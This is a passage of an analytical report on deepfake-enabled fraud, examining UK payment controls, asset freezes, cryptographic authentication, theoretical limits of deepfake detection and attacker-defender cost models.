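The UK's Confirmation of Payee check compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. The country's payments regulator, the PSR, reports that the check now covers over 99% of the firms that use Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system. To pass the check, an impostor who claims that a supplier has new bank details needs an account in the supplier's name, but someone selling an imaginary investment can give the name of his own company.

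A clean before-and-after comparison is impossible, because the name checks began in 2019 and comparable figures for authorised fraud begin in 2020. Losses rose by 39% in 2021 and fell by 17% in 2022, to £485.2 million. Matt Cox, an executive at the fraud software company FICO, partly credits the name checks for the fall. But Phoebe Seers of Reuters reports losses of £576.4 million for 2025, about the same as in 2021. The mix of scams is better evidence of the checks' effect. Losses have fallen for invoice scams, which a name check should hinder most, but not for purchase or investment scams. Other bank controls and better-informed customers could explain some of this pattern.

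Delays help because many victims discover the impersonation as soon as they talk to the right person. By one account, a bank reported the Fideuram transfers as suspicious two days after the first message, so a three-day hold on large payments to new foreign accounts might have saved most of the money. Holding every payment would be intolerable for people buying a house, so banks hold the ones that look unusual. Banks still have to recognize an unusual payment, but a more convincing fake voice doesn't make the payment look more normal.

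Bank branch staff in Britain also call the police when a customer seems to be the victim of a scam, under a scheme called the Banking Protocol. They made 12,034 emergency calls in 2025, and UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million in losses that year.

### What mandatory refunds changed in Britain

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Seers reports that no other country requires this. The refunds come after the fraud, but having to pay them gives firms a reason to prevent it.

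The PSR commissioned a study of the rule's first year, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which found that the value of scams sent over Faster Payments was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent. One firm said its new liability was the main reason it had invested in controls, including holds on risky payments, closer monitoring of incoming money and clearer name-check messages. The firm's losses were about half what it had forecast.

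The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by 23% at most. Frontier Economics takes this as a sign that the refund rule caused much of the fall, since the firms with the most fraud had the most to lose. But firms that start with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway. The evaluation also excluded name checks and the law on delaying payments, which may have caused some of the fall.

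The banks' own figures rose over the same period. Authorised losses increased by 19% in 2025, and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports a 22% year-on-year rise to £316 million in the first half of 2026. The two sets of figures differ mainly in timing. Frontier Economics counted scams by payment date and included only those reported within six months, whereas UK Finance's 2025 totals also include scams reported later, many of which probably took place before the refund rule.

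UK Finance (2026) replied that Frontier's method misses the slow scams that are growing fastest, and that the average romance victim makes 9.7 payments before realizing it is a scam. Both arguments have merit, but slow reporting explains less of the rise as time passes. Advance fee cases, which are presumably discovered sooner, also more than doubled in the first half of 2026.

Some fraud also moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If all of that rise were displaced fraud, it would offset about half of the £73 million gain. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew from roughly £59 million to £153 million, though they were already rising before the rule.

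The new controls and paperwork cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year. Frontier Economics found that the controls had made some payments more troublesome, but it found limited evidence of serious harm to customers or businesses. It did not find that the promise of a refund had made people careless, perhaps because only 24% of consumers knew about it.

### Freezing the money

When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer, the FBI's Recovery Asset Team asks the receiving bank to freeze the money, and follows it to a second account if it has already moved. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%.

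That rate doesn't apply to fraud in general, and the frozen sum equals about 3% of the losses reported to the FBI that year. Victims have to report quickly and know where the money went. British firms recovered 16% of the value of the claims they judged eligible for a refund. The British rate isn't directly comparable to the freeze rate, because frozen money hasn't necessarily been returned and British transfers arrive almost at once.

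Freezing one account can also protect the next victim. In March 2025 the team had an account frozen after a Missouri senior sent more than $1.3 million to it to buy a property. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognized the account from the earlier case and contacted the sending bank, which recalled the wire. Criminals can spread the money more widely in response. The FBI reports that some account takeovers involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts.

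### Keys, signatures and the voice as a password

A voice makes a poor password because it is public and its owner can't change it. In February 2023 a reporter for Vice got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a clone of his voice. That May, the chair of the US Senate Banking Committee wrote to six large banks to ask about their use of voice authentication. In March 2024 OpenAI called for phasing out voice authentication. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some institutions apparently still accepted it.

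None of these steps was a ban. British telephone banking losses were at a record low in 2025, so banks there have had little financial pressure to hurry. But Citi's July 2026 guidance tells clients to verify identity through independent channels because fake calls are hard to distinguish from real ones. Berisha and colleagues argue that even a deepfake detector shouldn't be the main safeguard for authentication or payments.

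Device-bound login replaces the voice with a pair of cryptographic keys. The customer's phone keeps the private key and gives the bank the public one. A login then takes three steps:

1. The bank sends the phone a random number.
2. The customer unlocks the phone, which signs the number with the private key.
3. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

A customer can read a one-time code aloud to a caller who claims to be from the bank, but can't read out the private key. The FBI has warned that criminals take over accounts by posing as a bank's support staff. It received about 4,700 complaints about account takeovers in 2025, with losses of $360 million.

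Authenticated caller ID also uses signatures. The phone company where a call starts signs a statement of how confident it is that the caller may use the displayed number, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. The system depends on the first company being honest and careful. The carrier that passed on the fake Biden calls had given them the highest level of assurance, although they displayed someone else's number, and it later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty. Even a correct signature authenticates only the number, not the person speaking.

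A camera or app can calculate a short digital fingerprint of a recording and sign it at the moment of capture. If someone later changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches, unless editing software has added a signed record of the change. A signed video of a screen showing a deepfake would pass this check. Most genuine recordings have no signature, so a missing one is weak evidence of a fake. A finance employee could rely on signatures only if the company's meeting software required them from everyone on the call.

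### Photos altered to spoil a deepfake

Another defense is for people to alter their photos before publishing them. The changes are too small to notice but are meant to make a deepfake generator produce a distorted face or the wrong person. Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested seven such methods on eight generators. They used face recognition software to measure how much each fake differed from the real person's face, with and without protection.

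The results depended heavily on the generator. PGD, a standard method that uses full access to the generator, increased the distance by about 80% on the older face swapper SimSwap but by only about 4% on two newer ones. Both newer swappers use diffusion, which builds an image by removing noise in many small steps and seems to remove much of the protection too. NullSwap, which disrupts how the generator extracts the person's identity and needs no access to the generator, more than doubled the distance on one of the newer swappers and increased it by about a quarter on the other.

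Protections made for one generator were mostly 30% to 70% as effective against another as protections made for that second generator. Compression, blurring and added noise also weakened them. On six of the eight generators, PGD kept 57% to 85% of its effect after such processing.

These protections therefore struggle with unfamiliar generators much as detectors do, and unlike detectors, they can't be updated. An attacker can save a protected photo and wait for a generator that is unaffected by the changes, or find an older, unprotected photo. Baek and colleagues tested only faces, but a voice would be at least as hard to protect, since a few seconds of any unprotected recording are enough to clone it.

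### Where the controls give way

The main objection to all these defenses is that criminals can manipulate the people who operate them. Citi warns that approval processes alone are usually not enough, because attackers use urgency and secrecy to obtain exceptions. Lloyds Bank (2026) describes criminals who tell customers that their own bank is involved in a fraud, then coach them to lie if its staff ask why they are moving money. Delays and warnings also do little for victims who still believe the scammer. When the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, 78% didn't know they were being scammed.

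Account recovery can undo the benefit of a secure login. A customer who loses a phone has to register a new one, and if the help desk identifies callers by voice, an attacker can get in with a cloned voice. A secure login also can't stop customers from sending the money themselves. In the first half of 2026, British cases of unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment, fell by 17%, while authorised cases, in which the customer makes it, rose by 25%. Criminals may be turning to persuasion as accounts become harder to break into.

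Adoption is also uneven. According to the PSR's *APP scams performance report* (2026), firms outside the 14 largest British banking groups handled 19% of consumer payments by value in 2024 but received 34% of the money lost to fraud. Some victims bypass the payment system by handing gold or cash to couriers. The FBI received about 725 complaints about such couriers in 2025, with losses of $312 million.

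The controls have worked best against criminals who pose as someone the victim already trusts and ask for a domestic bank transfer. British losses to impersonation and invoice scams fell while voice clones became cheap and convincing, so such losses can stay level or fall even as detectors get worse at recognizing new fakes. The outlook is poorer for investment and romance scams, and for money that leaves by cryptocurrency, foreign transfer or courier. Even where controls work, a rise in attacks can cancel the reduction in losses.

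## Is there a limit to what any detector can do?

A detector may miss a fake because it wasn't trained on that kind of generator. New training data can fix that. But no amount of training helps if the fake does not differ from a genuine recording. When fakes and genuine recordings are only partly alike, statisticians can calculate the lowest error rate any detector could achieve.

### Overlap and the smallest possible error

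Suppose recordings come in four types that differ in something measurable, such as the pattern of breaths, and that genuine recordings and fakes have different proportions of each type.

| Type | Share of genuine recordings | Share of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% |
| B | 30% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 20% |

A detector that goes by type is just a list of types to flag. If it flags C and D, it catches 50% of the fakes and raises a false alarm on 30% of the genuine recordings. No other list has a wider gap between those two percentages. The widest gap, here 0.2, is called the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and fake recordings:

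TV = the maximum, over every set E, of |P(a fake is in E) − P(a genuine recording is in E)|,

where E is any set of recordings that a detector might flag. TV is 0 if fakes and genuine recordings have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap.

The limit follows from the definition. Let m be the share of fakes a detector misses and f its false-alarm rate. It catches 1 − m of the fakes, and 1 − m can't exceed f by more than TV, so

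m + f ≥ 1 − TV.

A detector's false-positive and false-negative rates add up to at least 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of genuine and fake recordings. The two rates are equal at the equal error rate (EER), so the EER is at least (1 − TV)/2. If TV is 0.2, the EER is at least 40%, and no detector can be more than 60% accurate on an equal mix of fakes and genuine recordings.

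The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of fakes caught against the false-alarm rate. That curve can never rise above f + TV, or above 1, and the area under this ceiling gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

or 0.68 when TV is 0.2. In the four-type example the best AUC is only about 0.62, because the curve touches the ceiling at just one threshold. For a bank that tolerates 0.1% false alarms the limit is harsher, since at a TV of 0.2 even a perfect detector would catch at most 20.1% of the fakes.

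### What a good score proves

The same formulas also give a minimum TV from a detector's measured performance. One leading entry in ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 3.3%, so TV on that test set must be at least 1 − 2 × 0.033, or 0.934. If the AUC is known instead, TV must be at least 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)). The table applies these formulas to results from earlier sections.

| Test | Result | TV is at least |
|---|---|---|
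| ASVspoof 5, team T27 | EER 3.3% | 0.934 |
| DeepSpeak videos of 2025, detector trained on that version | AUC 0.998 | 0.94 |
| Real-world audio of 2024, best commercial detector | AUC 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Real-world video of 2024, best retrained detector | AUC 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Voice clones, 50 listeners | Accuracy 52% | 0.04 |

The last row shows only that these listeners found little difference between clones and real speech, not that the two are almost identical. Fakes that go undetected may still contain detectable traces. The 2025 DeepSpeak fakes had plenty, but the older detector hadn't learned them.

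High values can also mislead, because TV reflects every difference between the genuine and fake recordings in a test set, including those unrelated to synthesis. In 2021, most detectors in the ASVspoof deepfake task relied on flaws in the silences. If one fake in eight had a file format that no genuine recording shared, TV would be at least 0.125 even if the voices were identical. The leading ASVspoof 5 detectors probably also learned some quirks of their contest. The figure of 0.934 is valid for that test set, but TV could be much lower on a bank's phone line.

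Researchers would have to pass genuine and fake speech through the same rooms, microphones, codecs and file formats to isolate the effect of synthesis. A fraudster could still choose the generator, so the smallest gap between genuine and fake speech among the available generators would matter more than the average gap.

### Do better generators close the gap?

The AUC limit became prominent through research on text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived it for language models in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* They calculate that with a TV below 0.2, even the best possible detector has an AUC below 0.7. Catching 90% of AI text with a 1% false alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.89. They conclude that detection will get steadily harder, assuming that TV shrinks as more advanced models imitate human writing more closely.

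The mathematics is sound, but the assumption is harder to establish because nobody can measure TV directly for anything as varied as human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues tested it in two experiments. In the first, they trained small networks on an artificial language with sequences only three tokens long, which let them calculate TV exactly. Larger networks came closer to the original language. In the second, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with the kind of web text it had learned from. To make the calculation manageable, they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell as the models grew.

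Sorting words into groups can hide differences but can't create them, so the true TV may have been much larger than these estimates. The trend also may not hold for voices, since newer speech generators haven't consistently been harder to detect. This evidence is indirect, because the results also depend on the detectors. Still, a company that sells synthetic voices wants them to please listeners, which it can do while leaving traces no listener hears. A fraudster facing a detector has more reason to remove those traces.

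Phone lines also make detection harder. A line that treats genuine and fake speech alike can only reduce the total variation distance (TV) between them, because it destroys information and adds none about which is which. Berisha and colleagues argue that this kind of overlap between genuine and fake speech guarantees a minimum error for any detector. This is true whenever TV is below 1, but the minimum may be small. At a TV of 0.934, the lowest possible equal error rate (EER) is 3.3%.

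### When more speech helps

The limit applies to one sample at a time, but a detector may get more than one. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) made this reply to the pessimistic view in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, using the example of a social media account with many posts, all written either by a person or by a bot.

In the four-type example, flagging types C and D is right 60% of the time for one recording. Among 25 independent recordings from the same source, on average 7.5 will be type C or D if the source is genuine and 12.5 if it is fake. Calling the source fake when ten or more are type C or D is right about 85% of the time. With 100 recordings and a cutoff of 40, it is right about 98% of the time.

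Chakraborty and colleagues prove that detection is possible at any TV above zero, given enough independent samples. The number required grows roughly as

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUC)),

so halving TV quadruples the number of samples. At a TV of 0.2, the first factor is 25, and at 0.01 it is 10,000.

They also tested the idea on news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs. The AUC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the passages got longer. When they gave a simple detector two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores formed bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage would raise the AUC only to about 0.81, so the new training on pairs probably also helped.

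The earlier *Limits of Deepfake Detection* (Agarwal and Varshney, 2019) reached an even more hopeful result for deepfake images by treating each pixel as a sample. It shows that the best detector's error is at most (1 − TV²)^(n/2), where n is the number of pixels and TV is now the distance for a single pixel. For a million-pixel image and a TV of only 0.01, the error would be below one in a billion billion.

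That calculation assumes that the pixels are independent. Agarwal and Varshney made this assumption to simplify the mathematics and acknowledge that it is unrealistic. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually almost the same color. If the million pixels carried only as much independent evidence as 1,000, the formula would guarantee only that the error is below 95%, which is too weak to be useful. Both analyses also assume that the detector has the exact distributions of genuine and fake samples. A real detector has to estimate them from examples, and there may be none from a new generator.

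A long phone call gives a detector less independent evidence than its length suggests, as a large image does for its size. Suppose a detector cuts a ten-minute call into 60 ten-second pieces, and its scores for any two pieces have a correlation of r because they share a voice, a generator and a phone line. By a standard formula, the 60 pieces provide as much evidence as 60/(1 + 59r) independent ones. That is 60 when r is 0, about nine when r is 0.1, and about two when r is 0.5. A longer call raises the number, but never above 1/r. Chakraborty and colleagues likewise find that a detector needs more samples when the samples are dependent.

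A longer call therefore helps most when it brings out new kinds of evidence, such as an unfamiliar name, a laugh or a reply to an unexpected question. It helps little if the only clue is a faint hum that lasts the whole call, or if a bad line makes every second of a genuine call sound equally suspicious. In the usual family-emergency scam, an accomplice does most of the talking in a real human voice, so averaging over the whole call would dilute the evidence of synthetic speech.

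### More conditions than anyone can record

Even if fakes differ clearly from genuine speech, a detector has to learn the difference under all the conditions in which it will be used. Berisha and colleagues argue that this is impossible because the conditions multiply across devices, surroundings, codecs, platform processing, speaking styles, languages, accents and generators. With ten options for each of these eight factors, there would be 100 million combinations, and a developer collecting 100 recordings of each would need ten billion recordings. An eleventh codec would add ten million combinations, while a new round of data collection covers only a few.

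They call the growing shortfall "coverage debt". Some combinations are hard to record because they are rare or, like bank calls, private. Others appear only after a detector is in use. Attackers can also look for the combination the detector handles worst.

Speech recognition works well even though it faces nearly as many combinations. Berisha and colleagues attribute this to structure common to all human speech, which recognizers rely on, whereas the differences between real and synthetic speech are inconsistent from one condition to the next. Their argument depends on that inconsistency. If a codec and a generator each left their own traces regardless of the other, a developer would need to cover 80 separate options rather than 100 million combinations.

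Detectors evidently learn something that applies beyond the conditions they were trained on. The detector that Wang and colleagues trained on 2019 data had an average EER of 17% over 14 collections, nearly all of them new to it, while guessing would give an EER near 50%. But almost none of what open-source audio detectors had learned applied to the real-world fakes of 2024.

The claim therefore describes some detectors well but is too strong as a general rule. A cleaner test would train a detector on one generator paired with one codec and a second generator paired with another, then test it with the codecs swapped. If errors stayed low, the number of combinations would matter much less.

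In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) presents a mathematical model of computer security in which a defender has to protect many "surfaces", or points of attack, with one budget. If information about attacks on one surface is fully useful on all the others, adding surfaces gives the attacker no advantage. If it is useless elsewhere and the defender has to spread the budget thinly, protection on each surface falls toward zero as the number of surfaces grows. The coverage argument corresponds to the second case, and the detection results lie between the two.

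Bono also argues, without a formal proof, that organizations will spend too much on private defenses, which partly just divert attackers to other organizations, and too little on sharing information. This is a reason for banks to share recordings of confirmed fakes, since a generator that is new to one bank may already have been used to fool another.

### When both sides invest more

According to the coverage argument, the growing number of conditions gives attackers a permanent advantage. But in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that in some other conflicts, when both sides invest more, attackers tend to benefit at first and defenders later.

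In one of their models, a program has ten unknown flaws. The attacker and the defender search at random, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. If each finds two flaws, the attacker has an average of 1.6 that the defender missed. That average rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. It rises at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, and falls later because the defender has found most of the flaws the attacker finds.

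For impersonation, a "flaw" could be a combination of generator and recording conditions that a detector handles badly. Under the model, better AI tools on both sides would then help fraudsters until detectors cover nearly every combination, and help defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern.

| Condition | Does it hold for detecting fakes? |
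|---|---|
| The attacker can exploit gaps at lower levels of investment | Yes, new generators often get past existing detectors |
| An attack fails where the defender has full coverage | Nearly, in some tests on familiar fakes, but not if TV is low |
| With enough investment, the defender covers everything | Doubtful, since new generators and codecs keep appearing |
| The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point | Yes, if a detector checks every route |

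The condition that eventually turns the balance in the defender's favor is the doubtful one. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defense does not meet it. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, so if both sides fire twice as many missiles, twice as many get through. Similarly, if a call center uses a fixed detector that misses 3.3% of fakes and fraudsters make twice as many calls, twice as many fakes get through, no matter how many copies of the software the bank runs.

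Payment controls fit the hopeful version better because domestic transfers pass through a limited number of firms, and nearly all of them can adopt the same check. The remaining gaps are in foreign transfers and cryptocurrency. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks that manipulate people, such as phishing, for future work, so applying their theory to impersonation is an extrapolation.

The theory also requires defenders to invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that in cybersecurity, an attacker who invests something will have the advantage over a defender who invests nothing. A small bank that never updates its detector won't benefit from a shift that requires heavy investment on both sides. Attackers also face a ceiling, since a fake voice can't be more genuine than a real one. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, the underlying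 balance may matter most near such a ceiling, where defenders can no longer count on having the more capable system. If fakes reached the ceiling, the total variation distance (TV) between real and fake voices would be zero, and spending more on detectors would achieve nothing.

Defenders can instead add other checks. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates the chance that at least one of N attempts gets past n independent defenses as

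1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ,

where p is the chance that a single defense fails. Take three checks that each fail 10% of the time, for example a detector, a callback and a review of the payment. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%. A fourth such check cuts it to about 10% and a fifth to 1%. Each extra check therefore offsets about ten times as many attempts.

This result is much weaker if attackers learn from failure. If a fraudster can keep using a trick once it has beaten a check, Lohn's formula gives an average of 27 failed attempts, instead of about 1,000, before the fraudster beats all three checks. Detecting failed attempts then becomes more useful. With a 5% chance of exposure each time, only about a quarter of fraudsters would get through 27 attempts unnoticed. The formula also assumes that the checks are independent, but two employees who hear the same story may not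 judge it independently.

### One team on both sides of a contest

A 2026 contest offers some direct evidence on whether making or detecting fakes is easier. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes entries to both audio tracks of the ImageCLEF deepfake task, one for making fakes and one for detecting them. The comparison is fairer than most because Seunghyun Kim ran all the experiments for both tracks on a single graphics processor, so the attacker and the defender had the same skill and equipment.

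The detector scored 0.9522 out of 1 and caught every fake made by the participating teams. The team's fakes came first in the generation track with a score of 0.4304. Kim and colleagues see the gap between the two scores as a structural advantage for defenders, because a fake has to get past every component of a multi-part detector.

The two scores aren't on the same scale, however. The generation score multiplies sound quality by the rate of evasion. The winning fakes had a quality score of 0.719, so they would have scored only 0.719 even if they had fooled every detector. They evaded the other participants' detectors 61% of the time and the organizers' detectors 56% of the time. By that measure, the best attacker did well against typical detectors, while the team's own detector caught everything the attackers produced. The contest therefore shows a large difference between detectors at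 least as clearly as it shows an advantage for detection.

The detector also averaged the scores of its four components. Letting any one of them flag a recording on its own would have caused more false alarms. If four independent components each flagged 3% of genuine recordings, together they would flag about 11%.

The detector flagged as fake 11.25% of a set of genuine recordings the team had not seen before. At the bank with 100,000 calls, that rate would produce more than 11,000 false alarms. Even if the detector caught all 100 fakes, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

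Some of the detector's success, and perhaps some of its false alarms, came from the files' sampling rates. All the genuine reference recordings had the same rate, so Kim and colleagues labeled every file with a different rate as fake. This decided 1,440 of the 11,520 test files without any analysis of the voice. They suspect that some of the unseen genuine recordings also had a different rate, but they couldn't check. They also set the detector's threshold so that it would label a fixed number of files as genuine, based on a guess about how many fakes the contest would include. A bank would find it much harder to guess how many of its callers are fake.

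The attacking team also misjudged its opponents. It had built six simple detectors to predict which of its fakes would do best, but they ranked its two officially scored entries in the wrong order. A fraudster who can't test fakes against a bank's actual detector may make the same mistake, but one who can try repeatedly will eventually find out which fakes work best.

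## What overall trend do the measurements support, and would it have predicted the past?

A single contest can show which side was ahead that year, but identifying a trend requires comparable measurements from several periods. The four series that come closest start at different times, have large gaps and measure different stages of a fraud.

### Four series side by side

| Series | 2005–2014 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–2026 |
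|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-period error: best equal error rate (EER) in the main voice contest | No contest | 1.2% (2015) | 1.3% (2021, phone lines) | 2.6% with outside data, 8.6% without (ASVspoof 5) |
| Cross-period error: average EER of one simple voice detector on 14 collections, by date of its training data | No data | 20.3% (2015), 17.0% (2019) | No data | 11.7% (ASVspoof 5) |
| Cost per attempt | Tens of hours of studio speech, no price | Hours of speech, no price | No price | Free to $19 for a clone, no price for a whole fraud |
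| Recorded losses: all online crime reported to the FBI | $183 million (2005), about $1 billion (2010) | About $1 billion (2015), $3.5 billion (2019) | $4.2 billion (2020), $10.3 billion (2022) | $12.5 billion (2023), $20.9 billion (2025) |

The 2021 error rate comes from *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), the organizers' first paper on that year's contest. In the second row, the tests stay fixed and the training data changes, so the figures fall because newer training data helped, not because fakes became easier to detect.

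| Series | Direction | Rough size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-period error | Flat or up, as the tests got harder | Between no change and a sevenfold rise since 2015 | Low |
| Cross-period error | Up as the training data age | About one percentage point of EER a year | Medium for the direction, low for the size |
| Cost of the fake alone | Down | About ten-thousandfold in the speech required | High |
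| Cost of a whole attempt | Down | Unknown, probably much less than for the fake | Low |
| Recorded losses | Up | About 27% a year since 2005 | High for the total, but there is no trend for AI fraud |

Detectors have improved on fixed tests. The best EER on the ASVspoof 5 data was 2.59% during the 2024 contest. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper on a commercial detector, cites an academic leaderboard on which the best commercial system has an EER of 0.38% on the same data, and three others are below 0.8%. That is about a sevenfold fall in two years. However, testing new detectors on old fakes favors the defender.

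Some of those old fakes are still difficult to detect. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) has an equal error rate (EER) of 0.03% on the SpoofCeleb test but 3.60% on ASVspoof 5, where its EER ranges from 0.48% on the easiest attack to 7.74% on the hardest. The hardest attack, the ready-made version of YourTTS, was also the hardest for the contest's open entries in 2024.

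Speaker verification software has also made more errors against newer spoofing methods. *To what extent can ASV systems naturally defend against spoofing attacks?* (2024) tested eight verification systems from different years against 29 attacks from the 2015 and 2019 contests. Attacks that used neural networks consistently caused more errors than other attacks.

Taken together, the measurements suggest that attackers have gained ground since 2015. Fakes became far cheaper to make, while detectors' error rates on fakes from the same period did not fall by nearly as large a factor and may have risen. Confidence in this trend is moderate for voices but low for faces and video, which have no comparable series of measurements.

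### How detection and cost combine

A simple model shows how much better a detector has to become when attacks get cheaper. Suppose each attempt costs the attacker c, and the detector catches a share d of the fakes. Of those it misses, a share s succeed, and each success brings in v. Then

profit per attempt = s(1 − d)v − c.

The attacker breaks even when the detector catches a share

d = 1 − c/(sv).

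If 1% of undetected fakes succeed and each success brings in $1,000, an undetected fake is worth $10 on average. At a cost of $1 per attempt, the detector has to catch 90% of fakes to make the fraud unprofitable. At 10 cents, it has to catch 99%. Each time the cost falls tenfold, the share of fakes the detector misses must therefore fall tenfold too, here from 10% to 1%.

| Success rate if undetected | Takings per success | Cost per attempt | Break-even detection rate |
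|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | $1 | 90% |
| 1% | $1,000 | $0.10 | 99% |
| 1% | $1,000 | $5 | 50% |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1 | 99% |
| 10% | $1,000 | $1 | 99% |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 | 0% |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $0.10 | 90% |

None of these inputs is well measured. If the success rate is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the break-even detection rate could be anywhere from 0% to 99%. The model is therefore more useful for comparing changes than for judging whether a particular fraud is profitable. For example, controls other than detectors, such as callbacks and payment holds, lower the success rate s, and a tenfold cut in s cancels a tenfold fall in the attacker's costs.

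The cost in the formula covers the whole attempt, so cheap cloning matters less than you would expect from the price of a clone. If 10 cents of the $1 pays for the fake and 90 cents pays for labor, cutting the price of the fake tenfold raises the break-even detection rate only from 90% to 90.9%, while cutting labor costs tenfold raises it to 98.1%.

When the attacker pays for labor also matters. Suppose the fake costs $1, and a person then takes over each call that gets past the detector, at a cost of $5. An undetected fake is now worth $5 instead of $10, so a detector that catches 80% is enough to eliminate the profit. If the person's time costs more than $9 per call, the fraud loses money even with no detector. Potential victims who waste a scammer's time raise this cost, so the detector doesn't need to catch as many fakes.

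With a given detector, catching more fakes means flagging more genuine calls. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 calls, 100 of them fake, and its detector has an EER of 3.3% and scores that follow bell curves. It has to flag about 830 genuine calls to catch 90% of the fakes, and about 8,800 to catch 99%. To catch 99% with the same 830 or so false alarms, it would need a detector with an EER of about 0.9%.

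The sevenfold improvement on the ASVspoof 5 data is larger than that, so detectors may well be able to offset a tenfold fall in cost on familiar fakes. Their errors on unfamiliar fakes have often increased.

The model leaves out the risk of arrest and treats every attempt alike, though fraudsters choose their targets. It also leaves out fixed costs, but these matter little at scale. Deloitte reports that scam software on the dark web starts at $20, or two cents per attempt over 1,000 attempts.

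### Voice results up to 2019 as a forecast

At the end of 2019, a forecaster predicting the results of later voice contests would have had little comparable data. The 2017 contest covered only replays, and the 2019 contest ranked teams by a different measure. That left the 2015 contest, whose winner had an average EER of 1.2% and an EER of 8.5% on the hardest attack. A simple forecast is that the best EER stays at 1.2%. A more pessimistic one is that all future fakes will be like the hardest attack of 2015, which would put the best EER at 8.5%.

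| Later result | Actual EER | Compared with a forecast of 1.2% | Compared with a forecast of 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, phone lines | 1.32% | 1.1 times | 0.2 times |
| ASVspoof 5, outside data allowed | 2.59% | 2.1 times | 0.3 times |
| ASVspoof 5, contest data only | 8.61% | 7.1 times | 1.0 times |

The first forecast was almost exactly right for the 2021 phone-line task, but that was an easy test because detectors had to cope with new phone lines but no new generators. The organizers used the same speakers and the same 13 faking methods as in 2019 and sent the recordings over phone networks (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *ASVspoof 2021*).

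In the same year's deepfake task, which added speech from other sources, detectors handled compression fairly well but not the unfamiliar source data. The 1.2% forecast would have been much too optimistic for that task, and for ASVspoof 5 it was too low by a factor of two or seven, depending on the training data allowed. The pessimistic forecast matched one result almost exactly, but it missed the other two by so much that the match was probably luck.

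A cautious forecaster could have predicted a range of 1% to 9%. All three results in the table fall within it, though the result from the 2021 deepfake task probably doesn't. But the range is of little use to a bank because it covers both excellent and poor detectors.

Forecasts for a particular design would have been even less accurate. When Wang and colleagues used the AASIST design as a baseline in ASVspoof 5, its EER was 35 times as high as on the 2019 data.

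The estimate of how fast detectors age did better. Replacing 2015 training data with 2019 data lowered the simple detector's average EER by 0.8 points for each year between the two contests. At that rate, the average EER would have fallen to 12.9% over the five years to ASVspoof 5, close to the actual 11.7%. This is a fair check of the rate, but nobody could have made the forecast in 2019 because some of the 14 collections didn't exist yet.

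Recorded losses have been much harder to extrapolate. If losses reported to the FBI had kept growing after 2010 as they had since 2005, they would have been about five times the actual figure by 2015. A forecast in 2015 that losses would stay flat would also have been wrong, because they quadrupled by 2020.

### Perfect deepfakes and disrupted elections

In September 2019, the computer graphics researcher Hao Li told CNBC that perfectly realistic deepfake videos were six months to a year away. He was wrong about the date, since video software still had trouble keeping a face consistent in 2026. Voice clones and still images of faces have come closer to perfect realism, at least for human judges, but detectors trained on recent fakes catch nearly all of them in some tests.

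In early 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2026, 30% of companies would consider identity verification unreliable on its own because of deepfakes. This forecast is about what companies believe, so testing it would take a survey that asked them the same question, not data on error rates or fraud losses.

The most prominent warnings concerned elections. In 2024, when the United States, India, Indonesia, the United Kingdom and the European Union all voted, the World Economic Forum ranked AI-driven misinformation as the leading global risk for the next two years. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) finds no documented case in which a deepfake video decisively changed any of these elections. Deepfakes did circulate, including one depicting the late Indonesian president Suharto. The example most often cited as one that may have had a real effect is an audio recording released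 just before Slovakia's 2023 election, during a legally required media silence.

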